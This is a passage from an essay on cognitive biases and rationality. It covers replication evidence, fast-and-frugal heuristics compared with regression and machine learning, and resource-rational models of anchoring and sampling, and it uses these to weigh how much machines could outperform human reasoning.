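Keith Stanovich and Richard West looked for evidence that did not depend on first agreeing which answer was correct. If the supposed error comes from an intelligent reading of the question, people with more cognitive ability should make it at least as often as others, whereas they should make it less often if it is a real mistake.

*Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000) compared students' answers with their scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test. The correlation with correct answers was about .47 for syllogisms, .39 for the selection task and .35 for a set of problems in statistical reasoning. These correlations are moderate (at .4, test scores account for about 16% of the variation in answers), but all are positive. Students who avoided the conjunction error on the Linda problem also had higher SAT scores on average.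 This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the majority understood the question better than the experimenters did.

This is still not proof. Students who do well on the SAT have had practice at ignoring a story and answering the question the examiner has in mind, so they might share the experimenters' reading without reasoning any better. Also, on some base-rate problems like the one about the blue cab, the students who followed Bayes' rule did not have higher scores. Statisticians themselves have disagreed about the answers to these problems.

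In later experiments, Stanovich and West (2008) found more exceptions. When each person saw only one version of a problem, ability had almost no relation to anchoring, framing, base-rate neglect or the conjunction effect. More able students did better on the Linda problem only when they saw both options, not when they had to notice for themselves that one was missing.

Myside bias, the habit of judging evidence and arguments more kindly when they favour one's own side, was another exception. In one experiment, American students read that a German car was far more likely than other family cars to kill people in the vehicles it hit. Nearly four in five thought the United States should ban it. Others read that the dangerous car was an American one, the Ford Explorer, and only about half thought Germany should ban it. The more able students were about as biased as the rest. Myside bias still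 looks like a real error, since the danger was the same in both versions. A bias that is unrelated to ability may therefore still be an error, though this kind of evidence cannot show that it is.

### What large replications found

The debate over whether these effects are errors also assumes that the effects are real. The classic ones have replicated better than much of social psychology. The Many Labs project repeated four anchoring questions and one framing problem with thousands of people in 36 samples. It measured each effect as the difference between two groups in standard deviations, where 0.8 is conventionally large.

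The original anchoring effect was 0.93, and the effects in all four replications were larger, from about 1.2 to about 2.5. But here too people could have taken the figures for hints. One group was told that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet and another that it is lower than 45,500 feet, and then both groups estimated its height. The experiment shows that anchors affect estimates very strongly, but not how much of that effect is a mistake.

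In the framing problem, a disease threatens 600 lives. Half the subjects choose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. The other half choose between the same options described as deaths, either 400 for certain or a two-in-three chance of all 600. In Tversky and Kahneman's original study, 72% took the certain option in the first version and 22% in the second. The effect size was 1.13 in that study and about 0.6 in Many Labs, so the effect is real but roughly half as large as people had thought.

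Whether the framing effect is an error is also disputed. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, cites experiments suggesting that speakers use a frame to convey an unspoken message, and that listeners who respond to the frame are inferring that message. This explanation is convincing when a surgeon chooses to say "90% survive" rather than "10% die", but less so when the numbers already describe the outcomes fully, as they seem to in the disease problem.

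Gigerenzer reports that his group made the only attempt to replicate a classic 1973 study of people's estimates of how often letters appear in different positions in words, and found no systematic bias. He acknowledges that he is a party to the dispute, but the failed replication is still evidence against the original result.

### Which errors remain

The errors that are hardest to dispute are those that can be checked against facts. In one study, psychologists showed clinicians patients' drawings alongside the patients' diagnoses. The clinicians saw a link between paranoia and drawings with peculiar eyes that was not in the data, and they kept seeing it despite contrary evidence. Kahneman and Tversky note that calling this an error requires no theory of what probability means. By their count, only two of the twelve biases in their 1974 article concerned the probability of single events.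 Gigerenzer counted five of thirteen, so even by his count, his first objection does not apply to most of the biases.

Overconfidence is a real error, but people make it on hard questions rather than in general. People who say they are 90% sure of their answers are often right only about 75% of the time. Gigerenzer attributed this to experimenters choosing tricky questions. When researchers drew the questions at random, overconfidence disappeared in some studies but remained in others where the questions were slightly harder.

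Some errors are mistakes on almost any view of reasoning. Stich describes an experiment in which people tried to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told participants that they were doing very well or very badly, then revealed that these reports had been fixed in advance and even showed them the instruction sheet. Those who had been told they were doing well still believed they were good at the task. The doctors who answered 95% to the screening question were also mistaken, since no reasonable reading of the question makes that figure correct.

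Base-rate neglect as a general tendency is more doubtful. In the problem about engineers and lawyers, the experimenters said that they had drawn the personality sketches at random, when they had made them up. Gigerenzer had people draw the sketches from an urn themselves and reports that the fallacy largely disappeared. Kahneman and Tversky found in the same data that the answers still differed from Bayes' rule by 6.6 to 15.5 percentage points, always in the direction they had predicted. These results are better described as underweighting base rates than as neglecting them.

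Results from the usual version of the Linda problem, the framing problem and much of the work on anchoring depend on how people understood the question, so they cannot simply be counted as errors. More disputes of this kind are likely. The encyclopedia entry *Human Rationality in Research* (Hahn, 2026) describes the norms themselves as incomplete and still under development.

The first premise is therefore true of fewer errors than its early readers assumed, and it doesn't establish how much harm the remaining ones do. Gigerenzer and two colleagues searched more than a thousand articles on violations of logical norms for signs that the people who committed them earned less, had worse health or died younger. They found none. This is limited evidence that the errors are harmless, because a questionnaire that takes a few minutes is unlikely to reveal anything about its subjects' earnings or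 health. But anyone who wants to infer from these errors that there is a lot of room above human intelligence has to find evidence of large losses somewhere else.

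## When simple rules predict best in their environment

Even people's real errors may not be a sign of poor design. Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that many human heuristics fail in predictable cases but still do better overall than the alternatives. Their best evidence comes from comparisons of how well simple rules and statistical methods predict the same facts.

In January 2009, a passenger plane hit a flock of geese just after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost both engines. The crew had to decide whether they could glide back. The exact answer depended on the plane's weight, speed and altitude and on the wind, but the co-pilot later explained that pilots do not calculate it. *Learning From Small Samples* (Şimşek and Buckmann, 2015) describes the rule they use instead. They watch the destination through the windshield, and if it rises in the view, the plane will come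 down short of it. The crew concluded that LaGuardia was out of reach and landed on the Hudson River. Simulations later showed that the plane would have crashed on the way back.

The pilots' rule ignores nearly all the relevant information and works because of a fact about steady glides. In *Environments That Make Us Smart* (2007), Todd and Gigerenzer describe the study of ecological rationality as the search for such rules. Researchers in this field study which simple, specialised heuristics people use, and how those heuristics exploit the structure of information in the environments where people use them.

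The older defence of a rule that ignores information is that it gives up some accuracy to save effort. This is consistent with the headroom argument, since a mind with more time or computing power would do better without the rule. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue instead that "less-is-more": past a certain point, more information and computation make predictions worse, even when using them takes no extra effort. If they are right, a machine that could use all the information would gain no advantage from doing so on such a task.

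### Statistical bias and variance

Extra information can make predictions worse, even when it takes no effort to get. A learner sees only a sample, and a method that fits every detail of the sample will also fit patterns that arose by chance.

Imagine many learners who use the same method on different samples from the same source. The method's statistical bias is the distance between their average answer and the truth. Its variance measures how widely their answers scatter around that average. If the true value is *m*, a learner's estimate is *m̂*, and a new observation *y* equals *m* plus some random noise, then

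$$E[(y-\hat m)^2] = (E[\hat m]-m)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat m) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise}).$$

Expected squared error = (statistical bias)² + variance + noise. The cross terms disappear because the noise in the new observation is unrelated to the old sample and the learners' deviations from their average cancel out. No method can reduce the noise, so methods differ only in the first two terms.

Suppose a fertiliser raises a plot's yield by 1 kilogram on average, but plots vary so much that a single measurement has a variance of 16. A farmer could estimate the average effect by ignoring the data and always guessing 0. This guess has zero variance, but it is always off by 1, so its squared error is 1. The farmer could instead average the measurements. The average has no statistical bias, but its variance is 16 divided by the number of plots.

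| Rule | (Statistical bias)² | Variance with 4 plots | Error with 4 plots | Error with 100 plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the plots | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 × the average | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

With four plots, the farmer who ignores the data has a quarter of the error of the farmer who averages them. The two rules have equal error at 16 plots, and at 100 plots, ignoring the data gives about six times the error of averaging.

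The last row beats the other two when there are four plots. If the farmer multiplies the average by a weight *w*, the error is (1 − *w*)² + 4*w*², which is lowest at *w* = 0.2. But the farmer cannot learn the best weight from four plots alone, because it depends on the true effect, which the farmer is trying to estimate. If the fertiliser really added 10 kilograms, a weight of 0.2 would give an error of about 64, while the plain average would still give 4. To choose a good weight, the farmer needs to know something in advance, for instance that most fertilisers change yields by only about a kilogram either way.

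If the farmer has to predict the yield change on the next plot, noise adds 16 to each rule's error. With four plots, the errors become 17, 20 and 16.8, so the cleverest rule is only about 1% better than always guessing 0.

Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same thing with daily temperatures in London. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to random samples of 30 days. A fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree four, best predicted the other days. More flexible curves fit the sample more closely but predicted worse, which statisticians call overfitting. They then invented a climate whose true pattern was a polynomial of degree three. With 30 noisy observations, a degree-two curve predicted better than a degree-ten curve, even though only the degree-ten curve could match the true pattern given unlimited data.

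### How take-the-best works

The heuristic with the most thorough testing is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed as a model of how people make quick inferences. It decides which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. It uses cues, which are yes-or-no facts like whether a city has a football team in the top league. The validity of a cue is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs where it gives an answer at all:

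$$v = \frac{\text{number of correct inferences using the cue}}{\text{number of possible inferences using the cue}}$$

The rule then works as follows:

1. Rank the cues by validity.
2. Look up the top cue for both cities. If they have the same value, go to the next cue.
3. At the first cue where the cities differ, stop and choose the city that the cue favours. If no cue separates them, guess.

Suppose the top cue is whether a city is a state capital, the second is whether it has a top-league team, and the lower-ranked cues are whether it has a university, an airport and a trade fair. Neither city is a capital. One has only a team, and the other has a university, an airport and a trade fair but no team. Take-the-best picks the city with the team without checking the remaining cues. Another heuristic, tallying, counts all cues equally and would pick the other city, three cues to one.

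The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that people should use all the available evidence when they estimate a probability. Both rules break this old norm. Take-the-best ignores every cue after the first useful one, and tallying counts all cues equally even though some are better than others. Neither rule accounts for overlap between cues. For example, big cities with airports tend to have universities too, so the second fact adds less than it seems to.

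The advantage of these simple rules is that they require very little learning. Şimşek and Buckmann worked out how fast a learner can discover which way a cue points. If a cue is right 80% of the time, a learner who has seen a single pair of cities has the direction right with a probability of 0.8 and will judge the next pair correctly with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. That is 85% of the best score this cue allows, and after three pairs the figure rises to 92%.

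### Contests against regression and machine learning

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared both heuristics with multiple regression in 20 real environments. Multiple regression is the standard statistical method for finding the best weight for each cue. The problems came from biology, economics, psychology and sociology, and included predicting which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Each method learned from half of the objects and then judged pairs from the other half.

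Regression was the most accurate method on the data used to fit it but the least accurate on new data. *Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (Buckmann and Şimşek, 2017) reports average accuracies on new data of 72% for take-the-best, 69% for tallying and 68% for regression. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average, and the other two looked up 7.7. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall asking audiences at talks to guess the result beforehand. Experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, and nobody expected it to win.

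The result is real, but two features of the contest's design favored the heuristics. The researchers had converted every numerical cue into "above the median" or "below the median" to imitate people's vague knowledge, which discarded information that regression could have used. When they reran the contest with the exact numbers, take-the-best and regression tied at 76%. They also used ordinary regression, which has no protection against overfitting.

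Henry Brighton later compared take-the-best with stronger methods than earlier studies had used, on eight data sets, again with the numbers split at the median. These methods were neural networks, decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the answer from the most similar known case. Take-the-best was the most accurate on four of the data sets at almost every amount of training data, and on the other four at some amounts.

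Buckmann and Şimşek ran the broadest test, using 56 data sets, exact numbers and some of the best general-purpose learning algorithms of the time. The heuristics predicted well but were not the most accurate on average.

| Pairs to learn from | Data sets | Tallying | Take-the-best | Best algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53 | 69.4% | 68.9% | 72.7% |
| 20 | 34 | 71.0% | 71.2% | 74.2% |
| 50 | 19 | 72.7% | 73.9% | 76.0% |
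| 90 | 14 | 73.9% | 75.8% | 77.7% |

Smaller data sets drop out further down the table, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The best heuristic was never more than 3.7 percentage points behind the best algorithm, and on many data sets a heuristic came first for at least part of the range. But random guessing would score 50%, so with ten pairs the best algorithm's margin over chance was about a sixth larger than the best heuristic's. The gap was wider when the researchers gave more weight to mistakes about objects that were further apart.

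### When the heuristics win and when they lose

Take-the-best seems to succeed because it ignores the overlap between cues. When researchers made it account for the overlap, by recalculating each cue's validity using only the pairs of cities that higher-ranked cues had not decided, its accuracy on new cities fell to the level of the more complicated methods. Estimating the overlap from a small sample adds more error through variance than accounting for the overlap removes.

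Ignoring the overlap between cues does not always improve predictions. Gigerenzer, who co-invented take-the-best, and Brighton tested both versions of the rule in two artificial environments. The version that ignores overlap did better where all the cues were strongly related to the answer. It did worse where the cues were independent of one another and each outweighed all those below it, even though that environment seems to suit take-the-best, which has no statistical bias there. Variance explained the difference in both environments.

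Environments that suit simple rules appear to be common. Şimşek studied 51 natural environments in 2013 and found several helpful structures in most of them. One is dominance, where one option is at least as good as the other on every cue, so any sensible rule picks it. Another occurs when the weights of the cues fall steeply, as in 8, 4, 2, 1. The lower cues together can never outweigh a higher one, so a person who checks the cues from the heaviest down and stops at the first difference gives the same answer as one who adds up all the weighted cues.

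All of these contests tested rules rather than people, because a computer calculated the cue validities and applied the heuristic without error. Someone who uses take-the-best with the cues in the wrong order, or in an environment where it fails, will predict less accurately than the computer did.

### Google Flu Trends

A rule that uses a single number did even better in the well-known case of Google Flu Trends, which used search queries to estimate how many visits to American doctors were due to flu. Its engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries and fitted them to data from 2003 to 2007. The estimates tracked the official figures almost perfectly in their first test, but they were too low during the swine flu outbreak in the summer of 2009, a season when flu is normally rare. Google then expanded the model to about 160 variables. The new version overestimated flu visits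 in 100 of 108 weeks, and Google closed the service in 2015.

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google Flu Trends with a simple rule, which predicts that the share of doctor visits that are for flu this week will equal the most recent official figure. Over more than eight years, the rule's predictions were off by an average of 0.20 percentage points, and Google's by 0.38.

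It is less clear that the rule predicted well because it was simple. A regression with two adjustable numbers, updated every week from the same official figure, did as well. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the test with the figures as first published, before later corrections, the regression had a slightly lower average error, 0.24 against 0.27. The rule also had better information than Google's original formula, which used only search terms. The economist Jennifer Castle argues in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* that people should not confuse simplicity with adaptability. That seems right here, because last week's figure tracks an unusual epidemic within days, and a complicated model that gave the figure enough weight would adapt as quickly.

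The evidence is better for a rule that people actually use. Managers at an airline and a clothing firm assumed that a customer who had bought nothing for nine months would not buy again. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that this rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing firm's, while a standard statistical model of buying behaviour misclassified 27% and 25%. The rule and the model did equally well at an online music shop.

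### Giving information less weight instead of none

The farmer who multiplied the average by 0.2 did better than both the one who ignored the plots and the one who trusted them completely. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) argue in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* that an intermediate method likewise does better than tallying, take-the-best or regression.

They start from ridge regression, a method that chooses the weights **w** to minimise

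$$\lVert \mathbf{y}-X\mathbf{w}\rVert^2 + \theta\lVert \mathbf{w}\rVert^2.$$

The first term measures how badly the weights fit the data, and the second is a penalty for large weights. The penalty has the same effect as a prior belief (one held before seeing the data) that the true weights are probably small. A larger θ means a stronger prior. When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression.

Now suppose the learner also knows in advance whether each cue raises or lowers the prediction. Parpart and colleagues prove that as the prior grows stronger, all the weights shrink and become equal. Only the relative weights matter for choosing between two objects, so an infinitely strong prior amounts to weighting every cue equally, which is tallying. With a different prior, which discounts the overlap between cues, regression becomes take-the-best when the prior is infinitely strong. In the farmer's case,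 always guessing 0 corresponds to an infinitely strong prior, using the plain average to no prior, and guessing 0.2 to a prior of intermediate strength.

They then tried the full range of priors on the 20 environments from the 1999 contest. A prior of medium strength beat both tallying and ordinary regression in every environment and with every amount of training data. The same held for the model that includes take-the-best. They conclude that discarding information is rarely if ever the best policy, and that the heuristics do well because they come close to a sensible prior. They also found that the heuristic's lead over regression can vanish with more data. Take-the-best predicted house prices better than regression after 20 training cases but worse after 100.

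In the contest with 56 data sets, a penalised regression with only ten pairs to learn from was right 72.1% of the time, ahead of both heuristics. It chose its penalty from the training data alone, which answers the objection that the best prior is easy to find by trying them all on the test but harder to choose beforehand. Naive Bayes also beat both heuristics. Like take-the-best, it ignores the overlap between cues, but it adds up the evidence from all of them, so take-the-best apparently lost accuracy by ignoring the remaining cues, while ignoring the overlap was a good idea.

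Heuristics may still be useful as a starting point for such methods. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) describes a regression that pulls its weights towards those implied by tallying or take-the-best instead of towards zero. It behaves much like the heuristic when it has little data, but can move away from it as the data increase.

### Machines that learn their priors

A machine can also get its prior from other problems. TabPFN is a neural network that makes predictions from small tables of data, such as test results for a few hundred patients. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, wrote a program that generates artificial tables by making up a network of causes and effects and adding noise. They generated about 100 million of these tables, hid some of the answers in each, and trained TabPFN to fill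 them in. Given a real table, TabPFN predicts the missing entries in one pass, without further training. In effect, it approximates Bayesian prediction, with the artificial tables as its prior.

On real tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN beat the strongest established methods on most data sets. In 2.8 seconds, it outperformed a combination of other methods that had each been tuned for four hours. *TabPFN* (2025), a paper that explains the system to statisticians, reports that it sometimes beats the lasso, a regression that sets many weights to zero, even on problems that satisfy the lasso's assumptions exactly.

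TabPFN has done less well in other tests. *PMLBmini* (Knauer, Grimm and Rodner, 2024) compared an earlier version and several automated methods with logistic regression, a technique many decades old, on 44 data sets of at most 500 rows. Logistic regression came within 3% of the best method on 55% of the data sets. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) tested TabPFN on 12 medical problems. It beat the best of 12 established algorithms on two and lost on ten, mostly by very small margins. This was a hard test, because it compared TabPFN with whichever algorithm had done best on each problem, and some of the tables had over 100,000 patients. It also used version 2.5 of TabPFN, not the newer one in *TabPFN-3* (2026).

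Hollmann and colleagues' main comparisons did not include take-the-best or tallying, so they do not show how much better TabPFN predicts than these heuristics. Logistic regression performed well, which suggests that no method could predict much better on many small tables.

### Why every learner needs assumptions

Gigerenzer and Brighton write that "All inductive processes, including heuristics, make bets." Suppose, for example, that there are four kinds of berry, each either safe or poisonous, and a learner knows about three of them. The four kinds can be safe or poisonous in sixteen combinations. Whatever the learner knows about the first three, exactly two combinations fit, one where the fourth is safe and one where it is poisonous. Any rule for guessing the fourth is therefore right in eight of the sixteen cases, whether it is a sensible rule like "expect more of the same" or a silly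 one like "expect the opposite of what you have seen most".

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, extends this to learning in general. If every possible pattern is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on cases they have not seen. A learner can do better than chance only if it assumes that certain patterns are more likely than others and the assumption is right.

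The theorem averages over every conceivable world, and in nearly all of them the past is no guide to the future. Our world has a great deal of regularity, and a machine with better assumptions about it could beat people at every prediction anybody cares about. The theorem therefore doesn't imply, as people sometimes think, that no intelligence can be better than another across the board, which would also rule out people being cleverer than mice.

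Gigerenzer and Brighton draw a narrower conclusion, that a mind with little data must give up general-purpose learning and rely on a toolbox of specialised rules. TabPFN is some evidence against this, although it works only on tables. This single network handles data about medicine, chemistry or house prices, and it keeps variance low because it learned its assumptions from millions of other problems.

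### What "near-optimal" can mean

A heuristic is near-optimal if its expected error is close to the lowest among a given set of rivals, in a given environment, with a given amount of data. Calling it near-optimal has no definite meaning unless all three are specified. Always guessing 0 for a fertiliser's effect is a good rule when the true effect is weak, there are four plots and the only rival is the plain average. It is no longer the best choice if the effect is strong, there are a hundred plots or a rival farmer knows to multiply the average by 0.2. Likewise, take-the-best beat ordinary regression when the cues were yes-or-no and the data were scarce.

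The success of simple rules weakens the headroom argument. People who ignore relevant information may still be reasoning well, since in many ordinary environments a rule that ignores it comes within a few percentage points of the best methods available. In these environments, a well-chosen heuristic leaves little room for better reasoning from the same information, and some of what looks like poor design is a reasonable response to having few examples.

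But the defence covers only part of the catalogue of biases. It works when people have to estimate something from a sample, and the Harvard physicians had only two given rates to combine. Feminist bank tellers also can't outnumber bank tellers in any environment. These mistakes may still come from a habit that works well elsewhere, but showing this requires describing the habit precisely and testing it. Gigerenzer and Brighton themselves complain that representativeness and anchoring are labels, not models, so nobody can enter them in a contest against regression. The contests support take-the-best and tallying, which are not the heuristics that Tversky and Kahneman blamed for the errors.

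The success of simple rules also leaves the gap between humans and possible machines largely intact. More data reduces variance but not the statistical bias of a rigid rule, so a shortcut that is excellent for someone who has seen twenty houses is a handicap for a machine with records of twenty million. Even with only twenty houses, the machine can start from better assumptions because it has learned from many other problems.

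People who take the ecological view can still expect machines to far surpass human intelligence. *Biases are engines of cognition* (2022), an essay by the AI safety company Conjecture, describes cognitive biases as the means by which the mind exploits regularities in the world, but says that together they fall far short of perfect reasoning.

Scarce data cannot explain every human error. Chess players can see the whole position, and when they make a bad move, it is usually because there were too many possible continuations to work through.

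## Biases as the best use of limited computation

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon used chess to show why nobody can be perfectly rational. As Lieder (2017) recounts in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, finding the optimal move would require considering about 10¹²⁰ possible continuations. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need around 10¹⁰² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Every player, human or machine, therefore has to choose a move before checking every continuation.

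Simon called for a theory of rationality that allows for the limits of the mind, an approach known as bounded rationality. He thought people often satisfice, which means taking the first option that is good enough. For example, someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from may see that the second always pays more than $5, and never look at the remaining five.

Simon held that a good strategy has to suit both the environment and the mind that uses it. Gigerenzer's school concentrated on the environment. Resource rationality is the view that a mind reasons well if it makes the best use of its limited time and computation. It gives the mind's limits as much weight as the environment. It also revives the older defence of shortcuts, that they give up some accuracy to save effort, and makes that defence precise enough to test.

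### Choosing how much to think

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best mental procedure *h*\* as the one with the highest expected reward after subtracting the cost of computing. In simplified form,

$$h^{*}=\arg\max_{h\in H}\Big(E[\text{reward}\mid h]-E[\text{cost of computing}\mid h]\Big),$$

where *H* is the set of procedures that the person's brain can carry out. The reward is the value of the resulting judgement or decision. The cost is whatever else the person could have done with the same time and mental effort.

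Suppose an hour of research would find a shopper a kettle worth £3 more than the first decent one on the shelf. If the shopper values that hour at £15, it is best to take the first decent kettle, even though research would usually find a better one. The same shopper should spend many hours choosing a house, because a better choice can be worth far more than the time it takes.

Working out the best procedure would itself take a lot of thought, which seems to defeat the purpose. Lieder and Griffiths answer that people never have to do this themselves, because evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly done it for them. These processes have limits too, so Lieder and Griffiths do not expect people's procedures to be perfect.

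In the 1990s, Stuart Russell and other computer scientists called a program "bounded-optimal" if no other program would do better on the same hardware. Psychologists later applied this standard to people. A machine that meets it will often take shortcuts, as people do.

If people come close to this standard, the second premise of the headroom argument is doubtful. Their errors would then result from limits on time and brainpower, and a designer working within the same limits could not do much better. Lieder and Griffiths even suggest redefining a cognitive bias as a departure from resource rationality. Many errors now listed as biases would then no longer qualify, though people would still make them.

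### Anchoring as an adjustment that stops early

When Americans estimate the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, they often start from 212°F, the figure at sea level, and adjust downwards because the air is thinner. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people who adjust from an anchor in this way usually stop too soon. Lieder and three co-authors asked when it would be sensible to stop. In their model, a person makes an estimate as follows:

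1. Start from the anchor.
2. Consider a small random change to the current figure.
3. Accept the change if the new figure is more plausible than the old one. If it is less plausible, accept it only some of the time, and less often the less plausible it is.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps, then report the current figure.

Statisticians use the same method, called Markov chain Monte Carlo, to explore probability distributions that are too complicated to calculate directly. After enough steps, the figure no longer depends on the starting point and reflects only what the person believes. But every step takes time, so the best number of steps is

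$$t^{*}=\arg\min_t \Big(E\big[\,|\hat x_t-x|\,\big]+\gamma t\Big),$$

where *x* is the true value, *x̂ₜ* is the estimate after *t* steps and *γ* is the cost of one step. The influence of the anchor *a* shrinks by a roughly constant proportion with each step, so the remaining bias is about (*a* − *x*)*rᵗ* for some *r* between 0 and 1.

Suppose the true value is 100, the anchor is 20 and each step halves the remaining bias. In the table, the total cost is the remaining bias plus the cost of the steps taken so far. (A full calculation would also include the error from the person's own uncertainty, which no amount of adjusting removes.)

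| Steps | Remaining bias | Total cost if a step costs 8 | Total cost if a step costs 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 40 | 48 | 40.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 36 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 34 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 37 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 42.5 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 49.3 | 6.05 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 56.6 | 6.2 |

If the time each step takes is worth 8 units of bias, it is best to stop after three steps, with an average estimate of 90, because a fourth would remove only 5 units. Someone who thinks ten times as fast should take six steps and will end up very close to 100. Both still have some bias towards the anchor, even though they have used their time as well as they could.

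This account fits much of what psychologists have found. People adjust less when they are short of time, distracted or drunk. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested the account directly in two experiments. Participants adjusted less when slow answers were penalized more heavily and more when errors were penalized more heavily, whether they or the experimenters had supplied the anchor.

Experiments by Joseph Simmons and colleagues found that paying people for accuracy makes them adjust further from an anchor when they know which direction to go in. In earlier experiments, payment usually failed to reduce the effect of anchors that experimenters supplied. This seemed to conflict with the model, because people who stop early to save effort should keep going if they are paid for accuracy. Lieder's account of adjustment would explain the difference. Someone who does not know whether the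 answer is above or below the anchor takes steps that partly cancel out, so taking more of them helps little.

The model gives a better reason for stopping early than for starting from a useless number. Lieder and his co-authors defend the starting point because a number in someone's question is often a clue, but that doesn't justify starting from a number spun on a wheel of fortune when people could have started from a guess of their own.

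### Deciding from very few mental samples

Psychologists asked people questions such as how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers closely matched those of an ideal reasoner who knew how long cakes really take, but individual answers varied widely. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argue that each person had called to mind only one or a few possible baking times, or "samples", and that likelier times come to mind more often.

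Sampling could also explain a bias called probability matching. If one lever pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, the best policy is to always pull the first. People tend to pull it only about 70% of the time, which is what they would do if they imagined a single outcome before each choice and acted on it.

Let *p* be the probability that the better option is right, and *q* the chance that most of the samples favour that option. A person who follows the majority is right with probability

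$$qp+(1-q)(1-p).$$

With one sample, *q* equals *p*, so when *p* is 0.7 the person is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The last column of the table averages over problems of every difficulty, from a coin toss (*p* = 0.5) to a certainty (*p* = 1), with all values of *p* equally common.

| Samples | Picks the better option when *p* = 0.7 | Right when *p* = 0.7 | Right on average |
|---|---|---|---|
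| 1 | 70% | 58% | 67% |
| 3 | 78% | 61% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 67% | 73% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 70% | 75% |

More computation removes the bias, since a mind with unlimited samples always picks the option more likely to be correct. But its accuracy stops at 70%, because it has no information that would identify the other 30% of cases. The example is also close to the best case for extra thinking, which is when *p* is 0.75 and unlimited samples improve accuracy over a single sample by 12.5 percentage points. If *p* is 0.5, no amount of thinking helps, and if *p* is close to 1, the first sample is nearly always enough.

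The small gains from extra samples have to be worth the time they take. Suppose a person wins a point for each right answer and loses one for each wrong answer, a sample takes one second, and acting on a decision takes five. On average across problems of every difficulty, the person earns 3.3 points a minute with one sample per decision, 3.0 with three and 1.7 with eleven. Under this scoring, Vul and colleagues find that a single sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling, because making more decisions makes up for the lower accuracy of each one.

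They also predicted that people would take more samples when more was at stake. For 25 published experiments on probability matching, they estimated the number of samples from how often people chose the better option. This number rose with the amount of money people stood to gain by choosing well, with a correlation of .61. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that people sample, since many other theories would also predict that people choose more carefully when more money is involved.

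The calculation also assumes that the samples come from a sound belief. Someone convinced that the worse lever pays out more often will choose it more consistently after more thought. Extra computation corrects the error from taking too few samples, but not errors in the belief itself.

### Can such models explain any behaviour at all?

A critic could object that a modeller who has already seen how people behave can make almost any behaviour look optimal by choosing suitable values for thinking time and the penalty for errors. In the sampling model, the best number of mental samples depends on how long a sample takes compared with acting, which nobody has measured directly. If acting takes as long as one sample and wrong answers carry no penalty, the best policy is to guess at random without thinking. If acting takes five times as long as a sample and wrong answers lose a point, one sample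 is best, and if it takes 500 times as long, about twenty are.

The list of available procedures is just as flexible. Lieder and Griffiths give counting and remembering as examples of basic operations the mind has, and applying Bayes' theorem as one it lacks. By that standard, the Harvard physicians who answered 95% to the screening question may have reasoned as well as their available operations allowed. But people can learn to do that calculation on paper in an afternoon, so if this is a limit, a little education removes it.

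Lieder and Griffiths warn that careless assumptions about the limits on the brain's computation could produce models that make "genuinely irrational behaviors" look sensible. They respond that these limits are real properties of the brain, which researchers can measure separately, for instance by testing someone's working memory or finding how fast neurons can fire. Where researchers have to estimate a limit from behaviour, they should judge the model by how well it predicts other behaviour it was not built to fit. Lieder and Griffiths admit that the limits are still difficult to measure.

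Some of the models have passed tests of this kind. In one project, a computer searched for the best way to choose between gambles when the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the rest. It found a rule that psychologists had not described before, which is to check only the payoffs for the most likely outcome and take the first gamble that pays enough. A follow-up experiment found that people do use this rule for the kinds of problem where it works best.

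People have failed other tests, which shows that the theory is falsifiable. When they earn money for each correct judgement of which way a cloud of dots is moving, they spend too long on each one, although the usual complaint is that people think too little. In experiments on planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent, and their choice of what to think about next matched the best strategy about 55% of the time. If the 86% figure held more widely, better use of the same mental resources would bring a real but modest improvement. However, the figure comes from a laboratory task, and Lieder and Griffiths say that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

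If biases come from limited computation, people who can do more of it should be less biased. Yet in Stanovich and West's later experiments, people with higher cognitive ability were often just as prone to anchoring and base-rate neglect. A defender could reply that quick thinkers' time is also worth more, so they should stop thinking at about the same point as slow thinkers. That may be right, but it is the kind of adjustment critics object to.

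### What lifting the limits would buy

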